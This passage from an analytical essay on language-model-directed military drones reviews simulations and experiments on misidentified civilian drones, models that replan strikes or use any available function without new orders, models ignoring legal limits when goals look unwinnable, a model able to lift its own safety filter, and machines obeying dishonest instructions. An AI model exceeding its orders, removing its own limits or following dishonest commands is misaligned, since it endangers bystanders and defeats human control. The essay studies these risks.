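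Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned defenders to civilian drones 134 times in 80 games. Given the odds that Acharya and colleagues set, those games probably contained only about 25 civilian drones, so the planner must have assigned defenders to the same ones repeatedly. It could reconsider every three or five seconds but often repeated the mistake. Reconsidering helps less than one might hope when the same software reviews the same information.

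The simulation was deliberately crude. It used clean stock images that didn't change with distance or angle, which made recognition easier than at the river, but the civilian drones closely resembled the hostile ones, which made it harder. The models were small and cheap, and nobody had trained them for the task. The result shows that errors concentrate on lookalikes. All three models would have seemed excellent in a test full of birds, and an army that tests its tank detector on tractors may not learn whether it mistakes ambulances for tanks.

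Models also still have difficulty combining several views, as a swarm must when one drone detects a vehicle and another strikes it. *AeroGround* (2026) tested 16 vision models on 2,250 questions about simulated scenes, seen from both the air and the ground. The best model averaged 54.4 per cent, while people reached 93.3 per cent. These were general-purpose models, and a dedicated detector trained on military vehicles could do better at detecting them, but it would lack the general-purpose models' flexibility, which makes goal-level orders attractive.

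A model can also judge one lookalike correctly and the next incorrectly. Acharya and colleagues compared two decisions by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model treated one civilian drone as harmless and had a defender hold its position near the perimeter, but treated another as hostile and sent a defender to capture it.

A drone at the river may see the same ambulance from several angles in one night. If any one of those looks can trigger a strike, the risk to the ambulance is higher than the error rate for a single look. Requiring several looks to agree before a strike would bring the risk below that rate, provided the looks were really independent, but the drone would miss more tanks.

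### Pursuing the goal past its limits

A system can also understand its order and perceive the situation accurately, yet do more than anyone intended. In one mild example, from a simulation by Nazzari and colleagues, two of six drones failed, including the one following a fleeing vehicle. The software replanned and assigned another drone to the pursuit without a new command. This was sensible because the operator presumably still wanted the vehicle followed. If the task had been a strike, the same replanning would have renewed an attack based on an earlier order, when the reasons for it might no longer have applied.

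The COLA agents showed similar initiative in simulation, frequently using whatever functions they had to solve problems that their instructions didn't cover. Ludwig and colleagues count this as flexibility, and it is in a search, but an armed drone's functions would include releasing the weapon.

Models may also behave worse when the goal is hard to reach. In 71 of the military scenarios, one side was more than three times as strong as the other, and the models sometimes proposed retreating too early and sometimes attacking recklessly. Li and colleagues report that models increasingly ignored legal limits when faced with unwinnable problems. These models wrote plans and controlled no weapons, but an operator at the river might well face a column too large for eight munitions.

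How much this matters depends on where the limits are set. "Stay inside the marked area" can be an instruction to the language model, or it can be a limit built into the flight controller and the weapon's release circuit that the model cannot change. Only the built-in limit holds if the model misjudges the situation.

A separate safety layer can still depend on the language model's judgment. In the simulated drone defence, a filter below the model normally keeps defenders a minimum distance from an intruder. When the model gives a defender the role "neutralize", the filter drops that limit so that the defender can ram its target. Acharya and colleagues designed it this way because a defence that can never touch an intruder is of limited use. But if the model mistakes a civilian drone for a hostile one, it can also remove the limit that would have kept defenders from ramming that drone.

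### People who delegate by setting a goal

In the best-known experiment on how people delegate to machines by setting goals, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them. Among those who used a machine, one group wrote explicit rules stating which number it should report for each roll, while another only set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

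About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote rules for a machine and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set it a goal. Writing a rule such as "if the die shows two, report six" forces people to spell out the lie. If they set a goal by moving a slider towards profit, they can leave the false report to the machine and avoid thinking of it as their own.

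An operator has a similar opportunity to leave the accepted harm unstated. "Strike even if up to three bystanders are near the tank" is uncomfortable to say and to have on record. "Nothing gets across before dawn" might lead software to accept the same three deaths without the operator ever stating a number. If the mechanism is the same, goal-level orders would lead operators to weigh harm less, as well as giving them less time to do so.

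There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be nearly as large among officers. The participants were anonymous, broke no law, hurt nobody they could picture, and kept the money, whereas an officer has been trained in the rules, may have a lawyer in the room, and can go to prison. The participants also knew what honesty required and had a motive to avoid it, while a careless operator may never have thought about the ambulance. Finally, the scale in the experiment had profit at one end, which practically invited people to cheat, and no sensible designer would give a drone operator a similar scale that set lawfulness against effectiveness.

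Officers, however, have stronger motives than a few cents. They want the mission to succeed and their own soldiers to live, and the people at risk are strangers. The experiment seems to be fairly good evidence that vague delegation makes it easier to avoid an unpleasant choice, but almost no evidence of how often trained officers would do so. A saved record of who gave which order should help, since it removes the anonymity.

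Köbis and colleagues also had people instruct language models in ordinary words. Participants did not always ask machines for more cheating than they asked of human agents, which suggests that plain-language instruction alone is not the problem. But the machines were far more likely than the humans to follow fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. When a machine replaces a lieutenant in the chain of command, it removes a person who might have objected to an order, and a general instruction to behave ethically is a poor substitute for that person.

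People who give orders may also feel less responsible for the results. In 2018 the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied volunteers who could earn small sums by giving another person a mildly painful electric shock, either by pressing a key or by ordering someone else to press it. To measure the volunteers' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event, the researchers asked them to estimate the delay between the action and its result, which people usually perceive as shorter when they feel they caused the result. By this measure, the volunteers had less sense of agency when they gave the order than when they pressed the key themselves.

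The measure is subtle, and the volunteers gave their orders to a person, who could share the blame. An operator giving orders to a machine, which can't share it, might feel more responsible than those volunteers did, or less, because the explosion would be hours away and out of sight. Feeling responsible also differs from judging carefully, since a pilot may feel little about coordinates that a staff has checked thoroughly. The finding gives armies a reason to rely on procedures, such as a required check of who uses the road, rather than on an operator's conscience to prompt that check.

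Conversational tasking may help give operators time to judge specific attacks. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) had ten drone operators, from novices to experts, run simulated rescue missions with four interfaces, for 400 trials in total. Compared with traditional command-based control, the language interface cut completion time by about 64 per cent and the operators' self-reported workload by 43 per cent, and raised the success rate by 7 per cent.

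The operators had to approve every plan before the drones acted, and could read a summary, the model's reasoning and the code. So requiring approval need not eliminate the speed advantage, at least when an operator approves a plan and not each strike. But faster missions don't show that the operators read the plans closely or would have caught a bad one. A commander could use the time saved to study the eastern bridge or to launch the next mission, and under pressure will be tempted to launch.

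### How the results bear on the three positions

The experiments help and embarrass each side to some extent.

| Result | Strict view | Permissive view | Shared judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence can produce different plans | Helps: the user may not know what will trigger a strike | Hurts, unless people fix the important values themselves | Hurts: operators must be able to anticipate performance |
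| Models recognise legal rules better than they apply them | Helps: people should make the legal judgments | Little effect if people set the target types; hurts if the model does | Hurts the case for delegating legal characterisation now |
| Recognition fails on lookalikes | Helps the demand for places without civilians | Makes "sufficient reliability" something to prove for each place | Favours asking a person whenever the link allows |
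| Models can take steps that nobody ordered | Helps the demand for strict limits and a way to stop | Could cause the "unintended engagements" it warns about | Requires limits that the model can't alter |
| People cheat far more through goals than through rules | Helps, though people also cheated more through rules than in person | Helps stated limits; hurts bare goals | Favours making a person approve a concrete list |

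The permissive view depends most on these findings, because it holds that a reliable weapon will carry out a careful person's intention. The findings don't refute that claim for a narrow order and a well-tested detector, but many of them count against extending it to an order whose details a language model fills in. The strict view is better supported, but its remedy, limits that people set in advance, resembles the rule-writing in the cheating experiment, where honesty was lower than when people acted for themselves. Better models would change several of these findings, perhaps quickly, but not the one about people.

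### The missing experiment

These studies examine the planner, the camera and the person separately, but the dispute is about what happens when they work together. An experiment to test this would not be hard to design. Officers trained in targeting law would receive the same simulated river, drones and intelligence, and would be randomly assigned to pick out individual targets, set explicit limits or state only a goal. Observers would record what each officer asked about the road before activation, and whether the officer noticed an error planted in the plan, such as a 50-metre margin where the order implied 500.

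The drones would then run the mission many times under different conditions, such as an ambulance on the bridge, a column that turns back or a broken communications link. A human platoon should receive the same orders in the same simulation. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a system that errs in 8 per cent of cases is worse than the lieutenant it replaces.

*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan military operations, calls the evaluation of models for this work an open question. Its own score weights mistakes by severity, and some mistakes are enough to fail a plan. The river scenario would need similar scoring, because destroying seven tanks doesn't compensate for hitting an ambulance.

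It would also need far more runs than researchers have managed with real drones. If a system completes ten flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a system with that failure rate would complete ten flights without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. Showing that serious errors happen in fewer than one mission in a thousand would take about 3,000 missions without a serious error. Changing the model or its instructions, or moving to a road with different traffic, would at least partly restart the count.
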